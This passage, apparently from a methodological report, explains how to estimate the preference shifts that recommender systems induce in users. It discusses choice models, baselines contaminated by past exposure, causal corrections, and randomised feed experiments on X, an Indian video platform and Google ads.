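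The type of mistake also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and compared an analyst who knew each person's bias with one who always assumed the logit rule with $\beta=10$. The wrong assumption did far more damage than any differences between the biases. For example, when a short-sighted simulated person headed for the only reward within view, the analyst who assumed the logit rule concluded that a larger reward further away couldn't be much better. Similarly, if Marta picks the first tolerable video without looking at the other nine, a logit model will infer that she prefers it to those nine.

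### How conclusions depend on the choice model

Every choice model is somewhat wrong, and Hazrati and Ricci show in *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users’ Interactions with Recommender Systems* that the best one to use depends on what it has to predict. They trained a logit model and CatBoost, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees, on 250,000 sets of 12 recommendations from a shop selling health and sports products. They then simulated five months of choices, periodically retraining each model on the choices it had already simulated.

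CatBoost predicted individual choices better than the logit model, with a precision of 0.16 against 0.11, but it concentrated the simulated choices on far too few products. Its average error in the Gini index, a measure of how unequally choices are spread over products, was 0.082, compared with 0.007 for the logit model. One reason is that CatBoost always selects the most likely option, while the logit model draws one at random according to the predicted probabilities. If a user picks cooking 60 per cent of the time and politics 40 per cent, always predicting cooking is right 60 per cent of the time, but a simulated year contains no politics. Drawing at random in those proportions is right only 52 per cent of the time but reproduces the correct mix.

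A rollout must sample choices in the correct proportions because each simulated choice becomes part of the history that determines later preferences. A model that always picks the most likely item could therefore predict that users' interests narrow even under a neutral policy.

In the same data, users chose none of the 12 products about 95 per cent of the time, whereas Carroll and colleagues' simulated users had to choose something at every step. Hazrati and Ricci leave open whether a choice model trained on one recommender's users can predict how those users would behave with another recommender. Estimating a natural trajectory requires this kind of prediction.

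Applying the same choice rule to every user adds another source of error. *From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) simulated two years of film choices by 2,461 users with 14 choice rules and five recommenders. It compared the genres each simulated user watched with those the real person had rated highly. With one common recommender, the most successful rule was the best fit for only 25.8 per cent of users.

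Giving each user the rule that had fitted them best under that recommender usually improved the match under the others, but only slightly. The largest gain in average similarity was from 0.873 to 0.878, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Ungruh and colleagues chose each person's rule using the same two years of data that they used for the test, so the gain on new data might be smaller. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of interpreting individual estimates. If some users always take the top recommendation and others compare all ten, applying a single rule to everyone will misattribute some of that difference to taste.

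Language-model simulators raise the same issue. *SimRec* (2026) trains a shopping recommender through conversations with a simulated user. When a different language model simulated the user, the share of relevant products among the top 100 rose by 0.78 percentage points, but the recommender put a relevant product first 1.66 points less often. A third model improved both measures. The changes are small, but switching simulators could change which of two similar policies an operator chooses.

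### Why good predictions on the logs are not enough

Held-out histories usually come from the same policy as the training data, so they test the model only in situations that policy creates. Suppose a user's taste for sport starts at 0.8, and each step moves it a tenth of the way towards sport's share of the feed. If the two differ by more than 0.3, the user finds the feed irrelevant and their taste doesn't change. When the logged feeds always contain between 70 and 90 per cent sport, the gap never reaches 0.3, and a mere-exposure model fits every history perfectly.

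The analyst then runs that model under a neutral feed with 40 per cent sport. It predicts that the user's taste will fall to 0.54 after ten steps, but it would actually stay at 0.8. If the deployed feed also keeps the taste at 0.8, the analyst reports an induced shift of 0.26, although the site has had no effect. Testing the model on another million histories from the same policy wouldn't reveal the mistake, because none of them includes a feed that the user would ignore.

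### Checking a model before relying on it

A better test holds out whole policies rather than individual users. The analyst trains the model on logs from some policies, uses it to predict what happens to users under another, and compares the prediction with that policy's logs. The held-out policy should differ from the training policies in much the same way as the neutral policy does. Carroll and colleagues could run such a test in their simulation by training only on the half of the data made up of the 72 concentrated slates and then predicting what happens under the neutral policy.

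The test should also compare simulated and real differences between policies, since an induced shift is a difference. When Zhao and colleagues used several simulators to reproduce a real randomised comparison of two ranking policies, the simulated effects ranged from 0.004 to 2.15 times the real effect. Random assignment matters because the users of the held-out policy may otherwise have been different from the start. Even a successful test checks only behaviour, so it can't distinguish stronger preferences from more consistent choices.

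An analyst can train several models, called an *ensemble*, and compare their predictions to find where the logs provide little guidance. If ten models make similar predictions on the logs but different ones for Marta's year under random slates, the analyst should have little confidence in their average. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models that share an assumption also share its errors. In the sport example, ten mere-exposure models would all predict 0.54. The ensemble should therefore include different choice rules and different kinds of preference change, as well as networks trained from different random starting points.

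Long simulations can also rule out some candidate models with little effort. Curmei and colleagues recommend deriving predictions from each psychological model and checking them against behaviour on real sites. For example, they note that a model in which people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time is unlikely to be realistic. An analyst could run each model in an ensemble under several policies and discard the models that produce such results.

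A *sensitivity analysis* measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose an analyst fixes Marta's consistency, $\beta$, at 2 and estimates that the difference between her interests in cooking and politics grew from 0.6 to 0.9. If her consistency might have fallen by up to 20 per cent or risen by up to 50 per cent, the true difference in December is between 0.6 and about 1.13. A 50 per cent rise in consistency would therefore explain the whole change. The analyst can report the 50 per cent figure and let readers judge how plausible such a rise is.

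*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for using logs to show that a digital twin is wrong, while making very few assumptions. A digital twin is a simulation that predicts how a real process would respond to different actions, so a user dynamics model is one. Cornish and colleagues explain that ordinary logs can prove some of these models wrong, but that showing a model is correct requires strong assumptions, for example that nothing unrecorded affected both the actions and the outcomes. They used the method with intensive-care records to test how a simulator of human physiology modelled sepsis.

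The approach builds on *bounds* developed by the economist Charles Manski, which allow for every possible outcome among people who didn't receive the treatment. Suppose 5 per cent of a site's users happened to see only neutral slates, and half of them picked politics from a final test slate. If the analyst doesn't know why those users got neutral slates, the other 95 per cent could have responded to neutral slates in any way. The share of all users who would then pick politics could therefore be anywhere from 2.5 to 97.5 per cent.

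These bounds would reject a model only if its prediction were extreme, such as 99 per cent. Cornish and colleagues derive bounds for sequences of actions that can be much more informative, but these also narrow only as more people receive those actions or the analyst adds assumptions. If the site had assigned those 5 per cent to neutral slates at random, the analyst could use their 50 per cent as an estimate for all users, allowing only for sampling error.

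## How the deployed system's influence enters the baseline

An estimate of users' natural trajectory is a *contaminated baseline* if it already contains effects of the deployed system. For example, if users have spent a year on the deployed feed before an analyst switches them to neutral slates, the estimate starts from preferences that the feed helped to form. Effects can also come from the data used to train the user model, the item features learned from that data, the catalogue, or other people who still use the deployed feed.

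### Users who have already changed

Suppose a user's interest in politics starts at 0 and keeps 98 per cent of its value each week, and the deployed system adds 0.02 a week. Then

$$u_t=0.98\,u_{t-1}+0.02=1-0.98^{t},$$

which gives 0.65 after 52 weeks. An analyst now starts with this user and runs a neutral policy that adds nothing. Ten weeks later, the simulated interest is $0.65\times0.98^{10}$, or 0.53. Under the deployed policy it would be 0.71, so the measured induced shift is 0.18. But a user who had never been on the site would still be at 0. The true shift is therefore 0.71, and the analyst has missed about three-quarters of it.

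The user model in this example is perfect, so better training wouldn't help. The figure of 0.18 is correct for a switch to neutral slates today, but not for the site's influence since the first visit.

A contaminated baseline hides more of the system's effect when that effect fades slowly. If interest kept 80 per cent of its value each week and the system added 0.2 a week, ten neutral weeks would remove most of the past influence, and the analyst would measure 0.89 of a true shift of 1.00. If interest never faded and the system added 0.02 a week, the analyst would measure only 0.20 of a true shift of 1.24, and a longer rollout would not close the gap.

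A contaminated baseline can also reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose that in week 53 the site starts demoting politics, so that its feed subtracts 0.02 a week. After ten weeks the user is at 0.35, which is 0.18 below the contaminated baseline. The analyst would report that the site had made the user less interested in politics, even though the user is still 0.35 above the path of someone who never used the site.

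Using initial preferences as the reference doesn't solve this if "initial" means the first week in the logs. In the original example, that reference would be 0.65, and the user would appear to have moved only 0.06 by week 62.

One remedy is to wait for the old effects to fade, but with 98 per cent persisting from each week to the next, they take 34 weeks to halve. The leftover influence would not fall below 0.05 until the user had spent 127 weeks on neutral slates.

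Another approach is to infer the user's preferences at the first visit and run the neutral policy from there, as Carroll and colleagues do in their second algorithm. This can work even when the inference is poor. Suppose the analyst knows that the site added 0.02 a week for a year, but wrongly believes that interest keeps 97 per cent of its value each week instead of 98. Working backwards from 0.65, the analyst infers an initial interest of 0.59, when the truth is 0. Running the neutral policy forward for all 62 weeks shrinks that 0.59 to 0.09, so the estimated shift is 0.63. The true shift is 0.71, and a perfect model with the wrong starting point gives only 0.18. The error shrinks because preferences fade in this example. Under biased assimilation, where small differences grow, a mistake about the starting point could grow too. The method also needs a record, or at least a good estimate,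 of what the site has shown since the first visit.

### What happened when X users switched feeds

An experiment on the social network X suggests that this problem occurs in practice. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 76 per cent had previously used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers could therefore estimate the effects of switching the algorithm on separately from those of switching it off.

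The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
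| All attitudes on policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect in the first column except the last is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. No effect in the second column is significant at that level, even though that group was about three times as large. The effects of switching on are modest. For example, people who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of President Zelensky.

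Fading alone wouldn't produce this asymmetry. In the arithmetic example, seven weeks on the deployed feed raise a new user's interest by 0.13, and seven weeks off it, after a year of exposure, leave a user's interest 0.13 lower than it would otherwise have been. The two experiments should therefore find effects of the same size.

Gauthier and colleagues found that the accounts people followed probably explain part of the difference. Users who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists. Users who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so their chronological feeds still showed posts from them. The researchers also used data from the minority of participants who installed a browser extension to see what their chronological feeds would have contained. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm ended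 up with 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed. So seven weeks of the algorithm changed the chronological feed, which an analyst might use as the neutral policy.

This would add a second error to the 52-week example. Suppose that after the switch to a chronological feed, the accounts a user has followed supply three-quarters of the deployed system's push, or 0.015 a week. The baseline after ten weeks is then 0.67 instead of 0.53, and the measured shift falls from 0.18 to 0.05.

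A baseline taken from users who have just stopped using the algorithm can therefore look almost the same as the deployed path, even if the algorithm has had a large effect. On X, an analyst who saw only the table's second column might have concluded that the algorithm didn't influence political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts users kept following may also help explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect of switching to a chronological feed.

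The experiment doesn't prove that the algorithm's effects persisted, because nobody was randomly assigned to switch it on and later off. People also chose their original feed, and those who had chosen the chronological one may have differed in ways that made them react more strongly. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that traits such as a desire for control could still explain part of it. The algorithm may also have influenced the chronological users in the past, since it was X's default and some of them had probably used it before opting out.

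Accounts that a user followed after first seeing the algorithm can carry its influence into the baseline. An analyst can avoid this by drawing neutral slates from the whole catalogue, or by building the chronological feed only from accounts the user followed earlier. Neither method removes the deployed system's influence on the preferences the user starts with.

### Training data chosen by the old policy

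A deployed system also influences the baseline through the data used to train the user model. If every logged feed in the 52-week example added the same 0.02 a week, a model could count the rise as natural change, as in the earlier sport example, and estimate the induced shift as zero. Starting from the user's true initial preferences wouldn't correct this, because the error is in the estimated dynamics.

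Researchers first studied this problem mainly as a threat to recommendation quality. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, used the term *algorithmic confounding* for what happens when a platform models its users' behaviour without accounting for its own recommendations. They simulated groups of 100 users with fixed preferences and measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When the recommenders were trained only once, users' behaviour became slightly too similar and then recovered. When the recommenders were retrained at every step on data they had helped create, the excess similarity kept growing, with no corresponding gain in how much users valued their choices.

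Because preferences were fixed, only behaviour converged. An analyst who fitted a preference model to the same logs without accounting for the slates could mistake this for a natural convergence in taste, and a neutral rollout of the model would then reproduce it. Testing the model on held-out logs might not expose the error. Chaney and colleagues point out that such tests favour recommenders similar to the one that produced the data, and the same could apply to user models.

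Engagement signals can misrepresent users' preferences. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* reports that X's algorithm amplifies content that conflicts with many users' own values, particularly those of Democrats. This may be because users reply to posts they oppose, and the algorithm learns from the replies to show them more such posts. The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test. If it is right, a model that counts replies as signs of preference would infer a growing taste for posts the user dislikes.

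Even a brief change to the feed can affect later data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports an experiment in which a Chinese short-video platform spent about a week boosting videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each user after one such video appeared. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, it was still 3.6 per cent above the control group's.

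The recommendations had changed too. Over those eight weeks, the share of treated users' recommendations that were games was 3.9 per cent higher than in the control group, while the share for books was 2.4 per cent lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. The researchers conclude that the recommender probably learned from users' responses to the videos, although they can't fully rule out that the celebrities strengthened users' attachment to the platform.

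Clicks on experimental random slates could retrain the recommender in the same way. Keeping them out of its training data would prevent this but make its recommendations somewhat worse.

### A causal correction and its assumptions

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) proposes a way to learn preferences from such logs without showing everyone random items. The method is a form of importance weighting in which each rating's weight is one over the probability that the recommender would have shown that item:

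$$w_{i,s}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{P}(\text{item } i \text{ shown at step } s\mid\hat\theta_{s-1})}.$$

Here $\hat\theta_{s-1}$ is the recommender's estimate of users' preferences after the previous step. If the site shows Marta a cooking video on 90 per cent of visits and a political one on 10 per cent, 100 visits produce about 90 cooking ratings and 10 political ones. Weighting each cooking rating by 1.11 and each political rating by 10 makes both topics count equally. Conditioning on $\hat\theta_{s-1}$ is enough because, in the causal model behind the method, past ratings affect the next recommendation only through that estimate.

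The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The user's true preferences are fixed and affect ratings at every step.
- Overlap holds at every step, for any set of items and any users.
- If the site never repeats an item, the second assumption fails. The method then requires that each user had some chance of seeing each item at some point, that recommending one item doesn't affect the ratings of others, and that a user's response to an item is the same whenever the site shows it.

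In two simulated environments, the correction predicted ratings better than ordinary retraining did. Training on items chosen uniformly at random worked better than the correction in most cases.

The simulations also suggest that some of the similarity Chaney and colleagues observed in users' recommendations may have come from the type of model rather than the feedback loop. In an environment based on real film ratings, the loop made recommendations more alike, and the correction reduced the effect. In another based on Chaney and colleagues' simulation, however, a recommender trained on random data made recommendations more alike than the loop did. To separate the two causes, researchers need to compare the loop's results with those of the same model trained on random data.

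The first assumption is the main difficulty for estimating preference change. The researchers suggest relaxing it by letting the preference model vary with time. That could give an accurate estimate of what a user likes at each date, which is 0.65 for week 52 in the 52-week example. But the correction only removes the bias from the recommender's choice of what to show, so the estimate still includes the effect those choices have already had on the user.

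### Item features learned from past behaviour

The examples so far have treated each item's features as given, but many recommenders learn them from the same interactions they use to learn preferences. *Matrix factorisation*, a common method, fits user vectors and item vectors so that their products reproduce the recorded behaviour. A video's learned features then depend on which users the site showed it to and what they did.

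The old policy's influence can also make the measured shift too large. The documentary about food prices is half about cooking and half about politics. Suppose the old policy showed it almost entirely to political enthusiasts, and its learned features are (0.1, 0.9) instead of (0.5, 0.5). Marta chooses it in December, when her preferences for cooking and politics are (0.5, 0.6) and would have been (0.6, 0.5) under the neutral policy. With the correct features, the documentary is worth 0.55 to her under both sets of preferences, so it adds nothing to the distance $D$. With the learned features, it is worth 0.59 under her actual preferences and 0.51 under her natural ones, so it adds 0.08.

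Learned features can also change meaning over time. Chaney and colleagues note that when a site refits such a model from scratch, the new dimensions may be hard to interpret in the same way as the old ones. A difference between Marta's January and December vectors might then reflect the refit rather than a change in her tastes. An analyst can avoid this by using one set of item features for the whole period, but if those features came from the old policy's data, their errors remain.

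A better remedy is to describe items by their content, using topics people have assigned or features extracted from the text, sound or images. Such descriptions don't depend on who watched the item, but they may miss things that behaviour reveals, such as which comedians appeal to the same people. Learning features from randomly shown items keeps that information but takes a lot of random traffic, especially for items that few people see.

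### A catalogue shaped by what the system rewarded

Even a random slate can only contain items that somebody has made. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from engagement ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. His article is a commentary, and he uses the argument to explain how experiments that find little short-term persuasion are compatible with serious harm to the wider information supply. Years earlier, Chaney and colleagues noted that companies such as Amazon and Netflix were producing content based on their customers' behaviour.

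In the X experiment, the algorithmic feed contained 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists than the chronological feed. Its posts had also received several times as many likes, reposts and comments. People who want to reach others on X therefore have a strong incentive to write more like activists than news organisations, although the experiment didn't measure whether anyone changed how they wrote.

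In the earlier sport example, random slates from a catalogue that was 80 per cent sport raised a user's taste for sport from 0.50 to 0.70. If the catalogue would have been half sport without the recommender, this 0.20 rise is part of the recommender's influence. A baseline that uses the current catalogue counts the rise as natural change.

This also affects people who have never seen the deployed feed, so an analyst can't avoid it by studying newcomers. One partial remedy is to give each topic the share it had before the site introduced the recommender. That corrects the mix of topics but not the items within them, since match clips made to win clicks may differ from the ones people would otherwise have made. Using only older items avoids that problem, but ten-year-old news would be a poor baseline for interest in politics. The videos creators would have made for a different recommender don't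 exist, so an analyst can't use them instead.

### Influence from people who still use the deployed feed

Marta can also encounter the recommender's effects through her friends. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model users who respond to unwanted changes in their opinions by clicking less. User $i$'s opinion at step $k$ is

$$x_{i,k}=\begin{cases}\alpha x_{i,0}+\beta\,\bar x_{i,k-1}+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,r_{i,k-1} & \text{after a click,}\\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\,x_{i,0}+\dfrac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\,\bar x_{i,k-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

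Here $x_{i,0}$ is the user's innate opinion, $\bar x_{i,k-1}$ is a weighted average of the opinions of the user's contacts, and $r_{i,k-1}$ is the position of the recommended content. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights of the first two. The second line omits the recommendation but keeps the contacts' opinions, which may reflect recommendations the contacts clicked on.

Suppose everyone's innate opinion is 0, the site always recommends content at 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.4. If everyone clicks every time, opinions settle at 0.33. If one user never clicks while everyone else does, that user still ends up at 0.17. An analyst who used this person as the baseline would measure an induced shift of 0.17, which is half the true shift of 0.33, because everyone would have stayed at 0 if nobody had clicked.

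Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that social influence continues without clicks, so their model isn't evidence of how strong that influence is among real users. But the assumption is plausible, and such influence would affect almost any experiment that changes one person's feed at a time. When Twitter kept 1 per cent of its users on the chronological timeline in 2016, for example, those users could still see posts that friends had found through the algorithm and reposted.

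Users can also influence one another's baselines without social contact, because a recommender learns from everyone's data. In the sleep-reminder experiment, treated users' clicks could have changed item features or popularity scores that also determined what the control group saw. The researchers think the effect was small, partly because only 10 per cent of users were treated and the campaign altered about one recommendation in 400. They note that any spillover would make the two groups more alike, so their estimates are probably too low. The problem would be more serious if the control group's "neutral" feed were a popularity ranking, since everyone else's clicks would determine its contents.

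The main remedy is to randomise whole communities, such as towns or groups of friends who mostly interact with one another. If Marta's entire community in the example received neutral slates and had no outside contacts, its opinions would stay at 0 and the analyst would measure the full 0.33. If a fifth of the social influence came from outsiders who still used the deployed feed, the community's opinions would settle at 0.06 and the analyst would measure 0.28.

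This design needs many more people than randomising individuals does, because members of a community resemble one another and each additional member provides less new information. Suppose a site randomises 20 communities of 500 people, and 2 per cent of the variation in preferences is between communities. By the usual formula, the 10,000 users provide about as much information as 900 users randomised individually.

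### Comparing the remedies

The table shows which sources of contamination each remedy addresses.

| Remedy | Users' past exposure | Selected training data | Learned item features | Shaped catalogue | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users on neutral slates from the first visit | Yes, for this site | Yes | Only if relearned from their data | No | No |
| Inferred initial preferences | Yes, if records reach the first visit | No | No | No | No |
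| Some random slates for existing users | No | Yes | Only if relearned from those slates | No | No |
| Weighting logs by the chance of being shown | No | Yes, if every item had a chance | Partly | No | No |
| Long-running holdout group | Yes for newcomers, slowly for others | Yes | Only if relearned from their data | No | No |
| Whole-community randomisation | Yes for newcomers, slowly for others | Yes | Only if relearned from their data | Partly, for local content | Mostly |

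A *holdout group* is a set of users whom a site keeps off the deployed system for a long time to measure its cumulative effect. Recruiting new users avoids most past exposure to the system, and keeping them in the group for years captures slow changes. But new users may differ from those who joined five years ago, and another site's recommender or friends who already use this site may have shaped their tastes before they joined.

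People also drop out of long experiments. In the experiment on X, 22.7 per cent of those who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9 per cent of those who didn't. The researchers checked that this small difference didn't account for their results. A year of random slates would probably drive away far more users, and those who stayed might be unusually patient or unusually fond of the catalogue's contents.

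For most sites, giving random feeds to a small group of newcomers, as suggested earlier, is probably still the best affordable design, provided the site bases item features on content. It deals with the first three columns and doesn't require inferring what established users were like years ago. Whole-community randomisation is worth the extra cost where people share a lot of what they see, as on a social network, but matters much less on a film service where most people watch alone.

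None of these designs recovers the catalogue that would have existed without the recommender. Randomising whole countries or language groups might come closest, since many creators make content for only one of them, but there are few such groups to compare and their creators would need years to adapt. An analyst who uses the current catalogue can still estimate how the choice of slates affects preferences, but should say that the estimate takes the supply of content as given.

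## Evidence from real users and randomised feeds

In February 2023, an Indian social media platform stopped personalising the feeds of about 2 million randomly chosen users and showed them random posts for the rest of the year. Another 6 million randomly chosen users kept the ordinary algorithm. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes the experiment and uses the pseudonym TipTop for the platform, which resembles TikTok and has about 200 million monthly users. The users shown random posts are close to the holdout group an analyst would want for estimating how preferences would change without a recommender's influence, although the experiment excluded new users.

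### A random feed on an Indian platform

The main results cover the first month and 231,814 active users of the Hindi-language version.

| Outcome in the first month | Control group's average | Effect of the random feed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the platform | about 7 hours | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 19 | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | 7% of all shares | −20% |
| Toxic posts shared per toxic post viewed | not given | +18% |

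A post counts as toxic if its text scores above 0.2 on Perspective, a Google tool that rates how likely a comment is to make someone leave a discussion. Based on the averages for toxic posts, sharing per view rose by only about 10 per cent (0.80 divided by 0.73). The reported 18 per cent is presumably an average of individual users' ratios, which can differ from a ratio of averages.

TipTop's algorithm normally ranks posts using a vector of each user's estimated preferences. For treated users, the platform replaced this with a random vector drawn from a region around the control group's average, so they saw roughly what an average user would see rather than a uniform random draw from the catalogue. Among the fifth of users whose feeds had been most toxic before the experiment, the treated group viewed 49 per cent fewer toxic posts in the month than the control group, which viewed 38. Among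 the fifth with the least toxic feeds, the treated group viewed 13 and the control group 10.

This neutral policy therefore pulls everyone towards the majority's taste, much as a popularity ranking would. It also retains some of the deployed system's influence, because the algorithm learned the average preferences from how users behaved under its own recommendations. Simulating uniform draws from the catalogue would estimate a different natural trajectory from the one these users followed.

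The Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the study, reports the same 27 per cent fall in views of toxic posts. It attributes the fall mainly to people who were more interested in toxic posts using the platform less. Kalra's CV still listed the study as a working paper in April 2026.

### Whether users' tastes changed

In the group with the most toxic feeds, viewing of toxic posts fell by 49 per cent and sharing by 34 per cent, so users shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. In the group with the least toxic feeds, viewing rose but sharing did not. Kalra concludes that users' behaviour depends mostly on tastes they already had.

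The higher rate of sharing per view doesn't show that tastes stayed the same, though that is a reasonable reading. Suppose a user likes to forward two toxic posts a month to a WhatsApp group. The user shares 20 per cent of the toxic posts if the feed contains ten, and 29 per cent if a random feed contains seven. If the random feed also weakens the user's interest, so that they forward only 1.6 a month on average, the rate is 23 per cent, still above the original 20. The rate can therefore rise whether the user's taste has weakened, strengthened or stayed the same.

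Kalra also fits a model in which the toxic share of a user's posts, $s$, depends on the toxic share of their feed, $q$, and their own taste, $p$:

$$s=q^{\theta}\,p^{1-\theta}.$$

The estimate of $\theta$ is 0.16, so halving the toxic share of a feed would reduce the toxic share of what the user forwards by only about 10 per cent. In the model, the feed affects sharing by changing what users think is socially acceptable, and a small $\theta$ means that this influence is weak. The model holds $p$ fixed, so we can't use it to tell whether a longer period on random posts would change $p$.

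The survey gives more direct evidence. Political attitudes did not differ detectably between the groups after the experiment ended, and with more than 8,000 respondents, Kalra could rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points. Smaller shifts remain possible but are hard to detect with a simple survey. If half of respondents would answer yes to a question, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,600 people per group, while detecting a 1-point difference takes about 40,000. Also, the survey asked about politics and attitudes to other social groups, which might not change even if someone's taste in videos did.

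TipTop was also a small part of most users' media use. The average user in the sample spent about 7 hours a month on it, while Indian social media users average 141.6 minutes a day across all platforms, or roughly 73 hours a month. If these users were typical, the experiment affected about a tenth of their social media use, and other recommenders still selected much of the rest.

Finally, the treated users had already spent time on the personalised feed, so the TipTop experiment measures the effect of switching it off. In the experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found political effects from switching an algorithm on but not from switching it off. The null result from TipTop therefore doesn't rule out a larger effect on people who had never used the algorithm.

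### Less time on the app and more elsewhere

A random feed is less enjoyable for most people because they have to look through more posts to find something they like. Users given a random feed logged in less often and were more likely to leave the platform. Those with the most toxic feeds at baseline viewed 23 per cent fewer posts and reported spending more time on other platforms. Those with the least toxic feeds did not view fewer posts. Kalra suggests that many of them came for "good morning" greetings to forward on WhatsApp, which other platforms don't offer in the same way.

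These changes in use make the random group harder to compare with a rollout. Suppose a user's taste for sport starts at 0.5, and each hour of viewing closes a tenth of the gap between that taste and sport's share of the feed. The deployed feed is 80 per cent sport and the random feed 20 per cent. After seven hours on the deployed feed, the user's taste for sport is 0.66. The induced shift that the analyst measures depends on what the user does under the neutral policy.

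| Under the neutral policy | Taste for sport | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours on the random feed | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 4.5 hours on the random feed, then no other videos | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 4.5 hours on the random feed, then 2.5 on another app with 80% sport | 0.48 | 0.17 |

A rollout with a fixed number of steps produces the first row, while a real experiment may produce a result closer to the last. Both can be correct, but they measure different effects. A regulator who wants to know what would happen if one platform stopped personalising needs to include users' move to other apps. An engineer who wants only the effect of selecting videos would need to hold viewing time constant, perhaps by paying participants to watch a set number of posts each day. Comparing only the treated and control users who spent the same time on the app wouldn't work, because a treated user who stays for seven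 hours probably likes random posts more than most people do.

Users can also influence one another outside the app. *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023), the experiment's registered plan, proposed randomising 20,000 neighbourhoods and villages, but the platform randomised individuals instead. Kalra argues that spillovers were small because few TipTop users follow one another. This is a good argument about what people saw on TipTop, but users also forward many TipTop posts on WhatsApp, so someone with a random feed could still receive posts that the algorithm had selected for a friend.

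### Giving both groups the same feed

When two groups see different feeds, a difference in their clicks could come from the feeds or from a change in the people. An experimenter can separate these causes by later giving both groups the same feed. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from their different histories.

Google's search-advertising team used this method to study *ads blindness*, in which people learn to ignore advertisements, and its opposite, which the team called sightedness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain the design. Write $Y(f,h)$ for the average response of people who now see page $f$ after a history of seeing page $h$. If one group has always seen the ordinary page, A, and another has spent months with a page that carries more ads, B, the difference between them is

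$$Y(B,B)-Y(A,A)=\underbrace{Y(B,A)-Y(A,A)}_{\text{changed page}}+\underbrace{Y(B,B)-Y(B,A)}_{\text{changed people}}.$$

Suppose people accustomed to page A click 30 of every 1,000 ads. On their first day with page B they click 24, because its extra ads are less relevant, and after three months they click 21. The difference is 9 clicks per 1,000, of which the changed page accounts for 6 and learned blindness to ads for 3.

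The design has two versions. In a *post-period*, the experimenter ends the treatment and shows both groups page A. This is simple but gives no results until the treatment ends, which can take months. In the other version, the experimenter draws a new random sample each day from people who normally see page A and shows them page B for that day only. Comparing each day's sample with the group that sees page B every day shows how the difference between them develops.

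Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and the same learning rate fitted all ten:

$$\text{learned effect at time } t=\Delta\,(1-e^{-\lambda t}).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the eventual change and $\lambda$ the learning rate. Their studies usually lasted about three months. If half of the change happened in the first 45 days, three-quarters would have happened by day 90, and an analyst could multiply the 90-day effect by 4/3 to estimate the final effect. Mere exposure also produces an exponential curve under a constant feed, but many other simple processes do too, so an analyst can't infer the psychological cause from the curve's shape.

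*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that seeing or clicking relevant ads with good landing pages made people more willing to click ads later, while poor ads made them less willing. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50 per cent over two years. A short experiment could have favoured more ads, because it would have recorded the extra revenue before people had learned to ignore the ads.

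Learned blindness may reflect a change in expectations rather than preferences. Someone may want a pair of shoes as much as before but expect the ads to be useless. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the hidden state has changed, but perhaps only the part that contains expectations. The same-feed comparison shows that the person has changed, but an analyst needs a survey or a choice model to work out how.

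The remaining difference can also be temporary. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment with about 300,000 users in each group. The experiment changed what the treated group saw when they first opened an updated application. After that, both groups saw the same regular page. The treated group viewed significantly fewer pages in the first week, but by the end of the third week the difference was no longer significant. Anyone who measured only the first week could have mistaken a brief disruption for a lasting change.

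### When the same algorithm shows different feeds

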